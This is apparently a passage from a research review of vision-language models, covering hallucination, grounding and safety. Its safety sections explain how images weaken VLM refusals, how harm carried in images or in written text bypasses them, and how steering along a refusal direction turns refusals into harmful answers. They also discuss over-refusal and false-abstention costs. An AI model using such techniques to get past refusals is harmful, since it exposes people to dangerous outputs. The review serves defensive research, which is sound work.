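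The method lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR<sub>i</sub> from 13.3% to 7.3%. Captions became about 11% shorter and mentioned 72.0% of the real objects, down from 80.6%, but hallucinated objects per 100 tokens also fell, from 1.12 to 0.58. Shorter captions alone could explain this drop only if more than half of the hallucinations were in the last tenth of the original captions, which seems unlikely. If the reported lengths are in tokens, each caption lost an average of about 0.6 hallucinated mentions and 0.7 real ones, a better ratio than Geigle and colleagues got from grounded captions.

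The method also raised accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, from 41.5% to 45.5%. Experiments that reduced the modality gap or trained models to decline to answer did not change these scores.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, trained the attention itself. For each question they built a target P, which gives most of its weight to the relevant patches, and compared it with the model's attention Q over the image patches. At each layer, the penalty is

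D = Σ<sub>i</sub> P<sub>i</sub> log(P<sub>i</sub>/Q<sub>i</sub>)

With three patches and a target of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), attention of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) gives a penalty of 0.83, and attention of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) gives 0.09. Because Q always sums to 1, the penalty affects how the model distributes its visual attention across patches but not how much attention the image receives.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the attention penalty improved its accuracy more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Accuracy at counting the intersections of two lines rose from 47.6% to 62.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 70.2% with the penalty. For locating objects in photographs, it rose from 16.8% to 26.3% and 35.8%, respectively. On RefCOCO, where the model already did well, the penalty added less than a point.

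This is the most direct evidence that training can improve grounding. On the line-counting test, the relevant patches received more attention than the average patch only after training with the penalty. The explanation from VQA-CPv2 fits poorly here because the main tests do not deliberately change the usual answers. But Esmaeilkhani and Latecki did not try random targets, which would show whether the location of the attention matters. They also did not test for hallucination, so their results do not show that better attention reduces it.

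### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

The yes/no format cannot be the whole explanation, because Geigle and colleagues found no consistent benefit on POPE or in captions. But the format does make gains hard to interpret. POPE accuracy can rise because a model answers yes less often, as with Video-LLaVA, or more often, as with Open-Qwen2VL. Questions about objects also cover only part of grounding. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on chains of causes and effects left POPE accuracy stable, and that models trained to hallucinate less still had severe problems with causal relations.

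**Caption length.** Geigle and colleagues' grounding training failed to reduce hallucination, and caption length does not explain why. Their results were similar with captions of about 10 words and about 95, although the longer captions contained a much higher share of invented objects.

**Familiar images.** All the models in Geigle and colleagues' results table hallucinated at least three times as often on Objects365 as on MSCOCO. Some of this difference probably comes from Objects365's longer list of object types, since an invented object counts only if it is on the list. POPE allows a better comparison because it used the same 80 object types for both sets of images. The basic Vicuna model's accuracy on adversarial questions fell from 81.4% on MSCOCO images to 70.8% on Objects365 images. Tests on familiar images therefore seem to underestimate hallucination. But they don't explain why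 grounding showed no general benefit, because only Llama-3 improved much on the unfamiliar images.

**Newer models.** Yu and colleagues' method raised LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy from 79.8% to 87.3%, but on four newer models the change ranged from −0.05 to +0.29 points. *SAVAA* (2026) compares four methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, including its own, which strengthens attention to the image. None beat the unmodified model's 93.2% accuracy on POPE's random questions. Errors in POPE's labels leave little room for improvement at that level. Even so, gains on LLaVA-1.5 are a poor guide to gains on newer models, and researchers still rely on it. For example, *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) reports its POPE and CHAIR improvements on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Yu and colleagues also used only older models for their caption test, so it is unknown whether the larger improvement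 on that test would carry over to newer ones.

A fifth explanation, which fits PostAlign best, is that the model learns to recognize when an object is absent. Ordinary referring-expression training doesn't teach this, because every description has a matching region. PostAlign's rejection token covers descriptions that have none. A good test would train two models on the same questions about absent objects and teach only one of them to draw boxes as well. If both improve equally, learning to draw boxes isn't needed for the improvement.

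### Longer reasoning and reliance on the image

Many recent VLMs write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could weaken grounding by adding text between the image and the answer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) lengthened a model's reasoning by steering its internal vectors, and found that the model then paid less attention to the image and more to the instructions. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models pay less attention to visual tokens than the models they were built from.

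Some of this decline occurs simply because the text gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly over 576 image tokens and 124 text tokens, the image would receive 82%. After 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it would receive only 21%. A low share does not imply poor visual ability. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that Qwen2.5-VL gave the image 2.3% of its attention on average, compared with 10.9% for LLaVA-1.5, yet it was better at counting intersections. A more direct test would be to swap the image after short and long reasoning and count how many answers change.

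The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) identifies "divergent thinking" as a key cause of hallucination, whereas earlier work attributed it to declining attention. *Seeing Through the Chain* found that answers almost never contained hallucinations when the reasoning had none. Errors in the reasoning may therefore carry over into the answer, but the pattern could also arise because easy images lead to both accurate reasoning and accurate answers.

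One proposed remedy, which *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025) describes in a survey, is to supply the image information again at critical stages of the reasoning. Another is to reason only when necessary. Wu and colleagues tested this on questions that require a model to outline an object from an indirect description. The scores are average overlaps with the correct outline, for the seven-billion-parameter model:

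| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 67.7 | 47.0 |
| Reasoning on every question | 64.3 | 53.9 |
| Reasoning only when the model judges it necessary | 68.9 | 57.2 |

Reasoning on every question made localisation worse on easy questions and better on hard ones. Reasoning selectively gave the best localisation on both. Its advantage over constant reasoning on hard questions is surprising, because the model should reason on those anyway. Learning to classify questions by difficulty may have helped in some other way. The test measures localisation, so it does not show whether selective reasoning also reduces hallucination.

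## Training and steering experiments on refusing harmful requests

Several teams suspect that VLMs refuse less reliably than the language models they are built on because visual tokens lie too far from the text on which those models learned to refuse. If so, even an image unrelated to the request would weaken refusals. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a blank image to harmful prompts raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers by 28%.

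Researchers have tested this hypothesis by moving the model's representations of images closer to those of text, either during training or by steering, which adjusts the internal vectors while the model runs, without changing its weights.

### The modality gap and unsafe answers across models

Yang and colleagues first compared finished models. They measured each model's modality gap with MIR, the distance between visual and text tokens across the language model's layers, and its unsafe rate on 750 harmful prompts from the HADES benchmark, each paired with a related photograph. After fine-tuning, MIR had a correlation of 0.71 with the unsafe rate. MIR after pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions, had a correlation of 0.78 with the eventual unsafe rate and 0.93 with MIR after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gap arises in pretraining, persists, and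 makes models less safe.

These correlations come from very few models. The paper mentions five but names only four. Its table of MIR values lists four public LLaVA checkpoints, a ShareGPT4V model that the team trained on a quarter of the original data, and the team's improved model. The table omits MiniGPT-4, although the paper names that model in the comparison. The two-sided p-values for correlations of 0.71 and 0.78 are about 0.18 and 0.12 with five models, and about 0.11 and 0.07 with six. The table doesn't reproduce the third correlation, since its values give 0.86 without the team's improved model and 0.90 with it.

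The checkpoints are also not independent. The table has two versions of LLaVA-7B with the same pretraining MIR (3.35) and two of LLaVA-13B that also share one (2.69). The fifth checkpoint, ShareGPT4V, has LLaVA's design but better captions, and its MIR is 2.48. A larger language model or better captions could therefore explain a lower unsafe rate just as well as a smaller gap could, so the correlation is little more than a reason to run an experiment.

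### REGAP's distance penalty

The experiment is REGAP, which adds a penalty to the first training stage, when only the projector is learning. For an input with m visual tokens v<sub>a</sub> and n word tokens t<sub>b</sub>, the penalty is the average squared distance over all pairs:

L<sub>sim</sub> = (1/mn) Σ<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>b</sub> ‖v<sub>a</sub> − t<sub>b</sub>‖²

The total loss is L<sub>pre</sub> + αL<sub>sim</sub>, where L<sub>pre</sub> is the usual captioning loss and L<sub>sim</sub> is the penalty. Because the raw penalty is much larger than the captioning loss, Yang and colleagues choose α during a warm-up phase so that the two terms are about equal, then keep it fixed. They use this penalty instead of MIR because computing MIR requires taking the square root of a large matrix, which is slow and numerically unstable.

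They describe the penalty as enforcing fine-grained matching, but it does not match any patch with any word. If v̄ and t̄ are the averages of the visual and word tokens, the penalty equals

‖v̄ − t̄‖² + (1/m) Σ<sub>a</sub> ‖v<sub>a</sub> − v̄‖² + (1/n) Σ<sub>b</sub> ‖t<sub>b</sub> − t̄‖²

The word tokens do not move during this stage, so the projector can lower the penalty only by moving the centre of the visual tokens towards the centre of the caption or by drawing the visual tokens closer together. For example, if the visual tokens are at 4 and 6 and the words are at 0 and 2, the penalty is 4² + 1 + 1 = 18. It falls to its minimum of 1 if both visual tokens move to 1, but then the language model can no longer distinguish the two patches. Only the captioning loss discourages this collapse.

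Yang and colleagues compared REGAP with several other methods on a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. MoCa, from the team that proposed MIR, adds a small trainable module that adjusts the visual tokens at every layer. RobustCLIP replaces the image encoder with one trained to give clean and maliciously altered images similar embeddings. CMRM, a steering method, uses safety data to move the model's internal vectors towards the positions they would have for text-only input. The table gives unsafe rates as percentages. In the last four sets of prompts, the text is harmless and the image carries the harmful content.

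| | Text only | No defence | REGAP | MoCa | RobustCLIP | CMRM | RobustCLIP + REGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, original images | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 60.1 | 59.7 | 44.8 |
| HADES, adversarial images | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 | 59.1 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 32.9 |
| HADES, related photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 38.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 31.2 | 29.3 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
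| MM-SafetyBench, writing | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 | 29.0 | 27.0 | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 38.9 | 34.9 | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 54.8 | 62.8 | 44.6 |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 33.6 |

REGAP lowered the average unsafe rate from 50.4% to 44.8%. The language model on its own had an unsafe rate of 12.4%, so REGAP recovered about 15% of the safety that LLaVA had lost. The largest improvement, 16.3 points, was on the related photographs, the same set used to compute the correlations. The rate hardly changed on FigStep and the combined MM-SafetyBench set.

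The best combination of defences, REGAP with a robust encoder called SimCLIP, averaged 33.5%, still more than two and a half times the text-only rate. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that combining REGAP with other defences brings safety to the level of text-only models on every benchmark.

After fine-tuning, the gap measured by MIR is 3.81 for the ordinary model and 1.85 for the team's own model. MIR is a logarithm, so the underlying distance is about seven times smaller (e<sup>1.96</sup>) in the team's model. If that distance were the main cause of the unsafe answers, we would expect a sevenfold reduction to prevent more of them than it did.

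It also did not reduce hallucination. Accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, was 28.0% before and 27.9% after. The paper reports that average performance on ten ordinary benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.5, but the ten scores it lists average 47.1 before and 46.5 after. Performance fell most on questions that require reading text in an image, from 58.2 to 55.6, as one might expect if the penalty draws patches together.

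### Other models and other explanations

REGAP did better on two other models. ShareGPT4V's average unsafe rate fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and it improved on both sets where LLaVA had not, including a drop from 46.9% to 35.1% on FigStep. REGAP can therefore sometimes reduce harm that comes from images. MiniGPT-4's average fell from 54.4% to 30.1%, but this average covers only HADES, because the model could not follow the instructions in the other two benchmarks. A model that weak may also give fewer harmful answers simply because it gives fewer useful ones. Yang and colleagues checked by hand that the responses were reasonable, but they report ordinary benchmark scores only for LLaVA.

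MoCa also lowers MIR, so it offers a second test of the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues built it to improve capability, and it raised average benchmark performance by 1.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9% for Mini-Gemini. It reduced unsafe answers on the related photographs even more than REGAP did, but on the other six sets the average rate of unsafe answers was 47.4% without it and 47.6% with it. Reducing the gap thus seems to help reliably only when the request is harmful as text and comes with a matching photograph.

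Closing the gap is not necessary for safety gains of this size, either. RobustCLIP and SimCLIP aim for stable image embeddings instead, and each slightly outperformed REGAP on average. REGAP alone gained 5.6 points and SimCLIP alone gained 6.2, but together they gained 16.9. The two methods evidently work differently, though nobody has explained why the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains.

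It is also unclear what REGAP changes inside the model. When Yang and colleagues applied the penalty at deeper layers, the unsafe rate on HADES's original images rose from 68.1% to about 70%. Applying it during fine-tuning instead could make the model collapse. They don't report how much either version reduced MIR, so it is hard to say whether the gap shrank without helping or never shrank.

Alternatively, the penalty may make images less informative. A model that gets less information from the image should behave more like its text-only language model and refuse more often when the text is harmful. The best control would be a penalty that draws visual tokens together at a point far from the words. If that worked equally well, closeness to text would not be the reason. Shrestha and colleagues used random image regions as a similar control for visual grounding, but no one has run a comparable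 test on REGAP.

Yang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal for REGAP. The results on ordinary benchmarks show that the model does not refuse everything, but they provide little evidence about how it handles harmless requests that sound harmful, which a cautious model wrongly refuses.

### Steering a model back towards text

CMRM applies the hypothesis most directly, by estimating how far images shift the model's internal vectors and moving the vectors back. In the table above, it did about as well as REGAP on average, but it made results on FigStep worse.

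Wei and colleagues tested CMRM again on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with explicitly harmful text and three kinds of image. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, fell by 31 to 33 points on MM-SafetyBench but by only 2 to 10 on HADES. On a third benchmark, RedTeam2K, it rose by 1 to 10 points. Accuracy on science questions fell from 64.0% to 45.2%, and the score on MME, a general test of visual ability, fell from 1,755 to 680. Moving the vectors back evidently removed much of what the model had learned from the image. CMRM worked far better on ShareGPT4V, where it lowered one of the attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench from 73.1% to 12.3%.

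Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-GUARD*, also attribute the loss of safety to the modality gap. They argue that in VLMs the gap weakens the distinction between harmful and harmless queries, which is clear in language models.

ShiftDC is more selective than CMRM. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, wanted to correct only the part of the shift that affects safety:

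1. Run the model on harmless and harmful text, and let s be the average internal vector for the harmless text minus the average for the harmful text.
2. For a new input, have the model describe the image, and run it again with the description in place of the image.
3. Let m be the internal vector with the image minus the vector with the description.
4. Subtract the part of m that lies along s:

x̂ = x<sub>image</sub> − ( m·s / ‖s‖² ) s

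Suppose that s is (1, 0), so that a higher first coordinate looks safer. If the vector is (−2, 0) with the description and (1, 3) with the image, then m is (3, 3) and the corrected vector is (−2, 3). The request then looks as unsafe with the image as it does with the description, and the second coordinate, which carries other visual information, is unchanged.

MM-SafetyBench attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded 49.2% of the time as text, 45.4% with pictures, and 69.3% with images containing writing. ShiftDC reduced the rate to 38.0% with pictures and 39.7% with images containing writing. Pictures lowered the rate relative to text in three of the five models that Zou and colleagues tested. The large increases came from writing in the image rather than from the presence of an image.

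Zou and colleagues checked for false alarms by asking four models to classify harmless inputs as safe or unsafe. ShiftDC raised the error rate by at most 1.6 points. This result is useful, but classifying an input as unsafe is different from refusing it, and the inputs came from ordinary benchmarks.

### Whether models recognise the harm

ShiftDC is based on the idea that images cause the model to represent harmful requests as safe. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, a linear classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless inputs with about 90% accuracy for text alone, but only about 65% with images. When Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on text and tested it on inputs with images, it labelled about 95% of the safe inputs and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. Successful attacks also caused a larger shift in the safe direction. Their shift had a cosine similarity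 above 0.7 with that direction, compared with less than 0.2 for failed attacks.

Wei and colleagues dispute this account. They point out that the earlier evidence comes from requests in which the text is harmless and only the image conveys the harm. Some harms, such as fraud, are hard to depict, so a model may fail to recognise them for reasons unrelated to its safety training. Rewriting the text could by itself also change the model's behaviour.

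They therefore kept the harmful text and added images. In the middle and deep layers, a classifier could now almost perfectly separate harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality. They conclude that the model detects the harm but enters a third internal state in which it does not refuse.

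The warnings are good evidence that at least some information about the harm reaches the answer. The classifier is weaker evidence because harmful and harmless prompts use different words, so it could separate them by topic even if the model's refusal mechanism received no signal.

Intervention experiments give better evidence. Wei and colleagues computed the direction from the average vector of 50 refused requests to the average vector of 50 answered ones. When an image moved a request's vector far enough in this direction, they removed that shift. This lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on HADES pictures from 77.3% to 12.2%, while ShiftDC lowered it only to 67.2%. Moving the vectors of refused requests towards those of answered ones produced harmful answers to 68% to 80% of them.

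These results show that the direction affects refusal, but not whether the model recognises the harm, because a direction computed from refusals and answers should control refusal either way. More attacks also still succeed against the method when the harm is only in the image. On that version of HADES, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 67.0% to 35.3%. The model's scores on three ordinary benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks do not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

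Both teams may be right about their own data, because a model could recognise a harmful sentence with or without an image and still fail to recognise the same harm in a picture. *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* reports that most of the eight VLMs it evaluates correctly identified unsafe concepts in images but sometimes classified them as safe. This suggests that seeing what is in a picture and judging it to be harmful are separate steps. Refusing the request is a third step, and a failure at any of the three leads to the same harmful answer.

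The cause might also be the training examples rather than the geometry. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* reports that models became safer after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, some of which were paired with rejections. If a model always had to answer when it saw images during training, thousands of times, it may have learned to comply whenever there is an image. A few rejections could correct that habit without moving images closer to text. However, a model that has learned to reject harmless instructions will probably refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

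### Images that resemble refusals

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found nearly the opposite geometry. They computed a refusal direction by taking the average internal vector for harmful text that a model refused and subtracting the average for harmless text that it accepted. In Gemma 3, images lay strongly along this direction whether they were safe or unsafe. Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 also separated safe and unsafe images poorly.

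Yet these models seldom refused. When D'Incà and colleagues asked five models to caption unsafe images, refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 22.9%, so a vector can resemble a refusal without causing the model to refuse.

This need not contradict ShiftDC. Zou and colleagues measured how a vector changes when an image replaces its description, while D'Incà and colleagues measured where the vector lies. The two teams also used different models and prompts. But the difference in results is a reason not to treat closeness to the refusal direction as a measure of safety, since part of that closeness comes from the mere presence of an image.

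The remedy is to subtract what all images have in common. D'Incà and colleagues ran the models on randomly coloured images, averaged the internal vectors and subtracted the average from the vector of each new input. If what was left pointed towards refusal, they pushed it further in that direction. They call the method MARS. The table gives the share of caption requests that each model refused:

| | Safe images, before | Safe images, after | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, after |
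|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Molmo2 | 0.1% | 7.3% | 0.2% | 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5% | 10.3% | 11.2% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1% | 2.2% | 14.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 22.9% | 51.1% |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 97.1% of the unsafe images and 99.2% of the safe ones. Reporting only the refusal rate on unsafe images would have made the method look excellent.

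MARS still makes models worse on harmless inputs. InternVL 3.5 refused to caption one safe image in ten. This may be partly because the size of the push equals the distance to the nearer of the two text averages, however weakly the input points towards refusal, so an image that is barely on the wrong side gets a full push. Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a test of academic subjects, also fell sharply, from 50.8% to 38.2%, although MARS is meant to leave harmless questions alone.

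The success of a direction computed from text suggests that text and images share some of the structure behind refusals, though perhaps not all of it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) steers with separate sets of directions for text and images. For Qwen2.5-VL, leaving out the visual set raised the success rate of one attack with altered images from 4.6% to 46.1%.

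### Whether an irrelevant image still weakens refusals

Much of the evidence for the original hypothesis comes from LLaVA-1.5 and models of its generation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten newer models on 472 harmful requests, with and without images. They also paired harmful images with harmless questions, and with a neutral request whose meaning depends on the image. These are the refusal rates across the ten models:

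| Request | Image | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 92.6% | 79.2% | 99.6% |
| Harmful | Blank | 92.5% | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Harmful | Harmless photograph | 95.0% | 77.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmful | Harmful | 90.9% | 67.8% | 99.5% |
| Neutral | Harmful | 65.3% | 10.4% | 93.4% |
| Harmless and unrelated | None | 2.6% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Harmless and unrelated | Harmful | 18.0% | 3.5% | 41.6% |

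On average, a blank image made no difference, and a harmless photograph slightly increased refusals. Individual models varied. With a blank image, GLM-4.1V's refusal rate fell from 79.2% to 71.8%, as the hypothesis predicts, but the rate for the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, rose from 85.6% to 95.6%. Qwen3-VL-2B also refused 41.6% of the harmless questions that came with a harmful image, so better judgement alone does not explain its extra refusals.

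The larger weakness in these models is in refusing requests when only the image conveys the harm. Li and colleagues found that the models refused the neutral request more often when the image contained the harmful request in writing, with the average refusal rate rising from 65.3% to 87.5%. The models seem to apply what they learned from text when they can read the harm, but less reliably when they have to infer it from a scene. Written reasoning didn't necessarily help. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the neutral requests paired with harmful pictures, while its reasoning version refused 50.8%.

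Li and colleagues tested only requests that models consistently refuse as text. If anything, this choice should exaggerate the drop in refusals when an image is added, so it cannot explain the small average drop. But an image could still change whether models refuse less clear-cut requests.

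## Training experiments on declining when the image is missing or wrong

A VLM that reliably refuses harmful requests may still describe an X-ray that nobody attached, and even leading models often do this. Ahmed and colleagues tried to train open models to decline instead, using TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). The matching stage teaches a model which image belongs with a question, and the declining stage teaches it to decline when the image is blank or wrong. They also tested the stages separately, which shows whether better matching is enough to make a model decline.

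### Why ordinary training permits mirages

Ordinary training minimises the average of −log p(A | Q, V), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer A for question Q and image V. The best possible model has a loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains when both the question and the image are known. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of H(A | Q). Ahmed and colleagues prove that ignoring the image therefore costs only

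H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose the text alone predicts the answer to a yes/no question 90% of the time, and the image always determines it. A model that uses the image perfectly has a loss of zero, while one that ignores it has a loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The gap between them would be 0.693 nats if the text gave no clue to the answer.

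They define a model's grounding as

G = E[ KL( p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′) ) ]

where V′ is another image drawn at random for the same question, and the KL divergence measures how much the two sets of answer probabilities differ. G is zero only if the image never affects the answer. In the yes/no example, two random images call for different answers 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, the divergence in those cases is 0.98 × ln 99 ≈ 4.50, so G is 0.18 × 4.50 ≈ 0.81. A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 99% has the same G, so G measures dependence on the image and not accuracy.

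The proof shows that the loss may barely penalise a model for ignoring images, but not that training produces such models. Models that do use images can also produce mirages. Ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so how a model responds to them does not affect the loss. A model could have a high G and the lowest possible loss and still describe a blank X-ray. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that models answer as if they had the image that usually accompanies such a question, but they assume this rather than prove it.

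### The two stages and the test

In the matching stage, each question comes with five candidate images: its own image, a wrong image from the same domain, a wrong image from another domain, and the images of two other questions. Training adjusts only the projector, so that the correct image has the highest cosine similarity to the question. This is contrastive training like CLIP's, and it uses no answers.

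The declining stage trains a small set of extra weights in the language model. It presents each of 3,000 questions in four conditions:

| Condition | Image | Response the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The correct image | The answer |
| Blank | A black image | The image is blank |
| In-domain wrong | For a chest X-ray, perhaps another chest X-ray | The image does not show what the question asks about |
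| Out-of-domain wrong | For a chest X-ray, perhaps a scanned invoice | The same |

The main test has 1,000 other questions from ten domains, each in the same four conditions. The mirage rate is the percentage of the 3,000 responses to blank or wrong images that are mirages. The main judge, GPT-5.5, reads the question, the response and a caption of the image the model received. It accepts a response that acknowledges the problem or describes the wrong image, unless the response also describes the missing subject as if it were there. A second judge, designed by Asadi and colleagues, reads only the response and also counts answers about the wrong image as mirages.

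Two people labelled 420 responses without knowing which model wrote them or what the judges had decided, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement with these labels, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.628 for the main judge and 0.468 for the text-only judge. The main judge caught 96% of the mirages that people identified, but people agreed with only 60% of the mirages it reported, so the mirage rates below are probably too high.

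### Better matching did not teach the model to decline

The matching stage alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%, as scored by the main judge. Under the text-only judge, the rate also rose in 14 of the 15 configurations (combinations of base model and random seed). Taken at face value, these results mean that training a model to match images with questions made it much more likely to answer without evidence.

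The human labels do not support such an increase. Based on those labels, the mirage rate was 39.4% for the original model and 34.8% after the matching stage, with overlapping 95% intervals. In an earlier version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini received the same captions and instructions as GPT-5.5 and also measured a decrease, from 49.3% to 41.8%.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from unreadable output. One response after the matching stage was ",metamodel", which both main judges counted as a mirage but people labelled unparseable. In the earlier version, GPT-5.5 found a substantive answer in only 43% of responses to in-domain wrong images and 25% of responses to out-of-domain ones. Accuracy on valid images also fell, from 49.0% to 36.4% on a separate set of 500 development questions. The new projector may have been sending vectors that the unchanged language model could not interpret.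 The matching stage clearly failed to make the model decline, but it is doubtful that it caused more mirages.

Ahmed and colleagues also prove that a contrastive loss can rule out models that ignore the image, but their theorem concerns a different contrast from the one in the matching stage. It uses the evidence advantage of each candidate image v for the correct answer a:

A(v) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, blank)

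The loss is −log( e^A(v<sub>0</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> e^A(v<sub>k</sub>) ), where v<sub>0</sub> is the correct image. A model that ignores images gives all five candidates the same advantage, so its loss is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. If images carry any information about the answers, a model that uses them can do better, so no model with G = 0 is optimal when this loss is added to the ordinary one.

They also trained on this contrast in the earlier version of the experiment. On 64 training questions, the correct image scored highest 93.8% of the time, up from 75.0%, but the mirage rate fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%, according to the text-only judge. This is better evidence than the disputed increase that a model can get much better at matching images to answers without getting much better at declining. The training teaches the model which image best supports an answer, but not what to say when no image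 supports it. The term for the blank image is the same for every candidate and cancels out, so the training has no direct effect on how the model responds to a blank image.

### Learning to decline requires invalid images

With both stages, the mirage rate fell in all 15 configurations, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The declining stage seems to account for nearly all of this drop. On the development questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mirage rate of 6.1% with the declining stage alone and 6.0% with both.

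The next table shows what happened when Ahmed and colleagues changed the examples in the declining stage and left out the matching stage:

| Training examples | Mirage rate | Blank | In-domain wrong | Out-of-domain wrong | False abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
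| Valid and blank | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Valid and in-domain wrong | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 53.8% |
| All four conditions | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Valid, blank and random wrong | 5.8% | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% | 48.4% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |

Training on valid images alone made the model more accurate but more than doubled its mirage rate, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The mirage rate may have risen partly because the training answers had a median length of three tokens, which leaves little room to mention that an image is blank. Telling the original model to answer directly and without explanation also raised its mirage rate, from 44.7% to 89.9%. After both stages of TIDE, the same instruction raised the rate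 only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

The last row tests whether practice in declining is enough. Ahmed and colleagues kept the valid images but added questions that no picture can answer, such as when it was taken. They call this condition generic refusal, although the questions are harmless. The model mostly learned to recognise that type of question. With blank or wrong images, it still attempted 95% to 100% of the questions in seven domains, but only 37% to 42% in the three domains about documents and text in pictures, whose questions resemble the unanswerable ones. Training on LRV-Instruction, a published dataset that includes false claims about valid images, also left the mirage rate high, at 73.9%.

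Models trained to decline also do so on new material if the invalid images are of a kind seen in training. Training without one domain still lowered the mirage rate in that domain every time, to an average of 9.0%. On MMStar, a separate benchmark with blank and wrong images added, the two training stages together lowered the rate from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. On HallusionBench, where the model should answer questions about misleading images, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error. TIDE teaches a model when to decline, but there is no evidence that it helps the model interpret an image.

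### The cost in false abstentions

The results for four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with both stages show what the lower mirage rates cost:

| | Mirage rate | In-domain wrong | False abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 37.5% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| Seed 0 | 14.4% | 35.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 15.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Seed 2 | 5.8% | 15.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
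| Seed 3 | 12.1% | 30.9% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

On average, false abstention rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. The mirage rate on blank images fell from 73.9% to 0.4%, but the rate on in-domain wrong images was still 24.4%. Seeds 0 and 3 barely improved on in-domain wrong images, and seeds 1 and 2 improved only by declining about a quarter of valid images. Among the 15 configurations trained with both stages, a version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of valid images and lost 17 points of accuracy.

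The seeds differ mostly in how readily the model declines. Both learned declining responses begin with the same token, so Ahmed and colleagues could make declining more or less likely by adjusting that token's score. When they limited false abstention to 10% on the development questions, seeds 0 and 2 had similar mirage rates, 11.9% and 10.3%.

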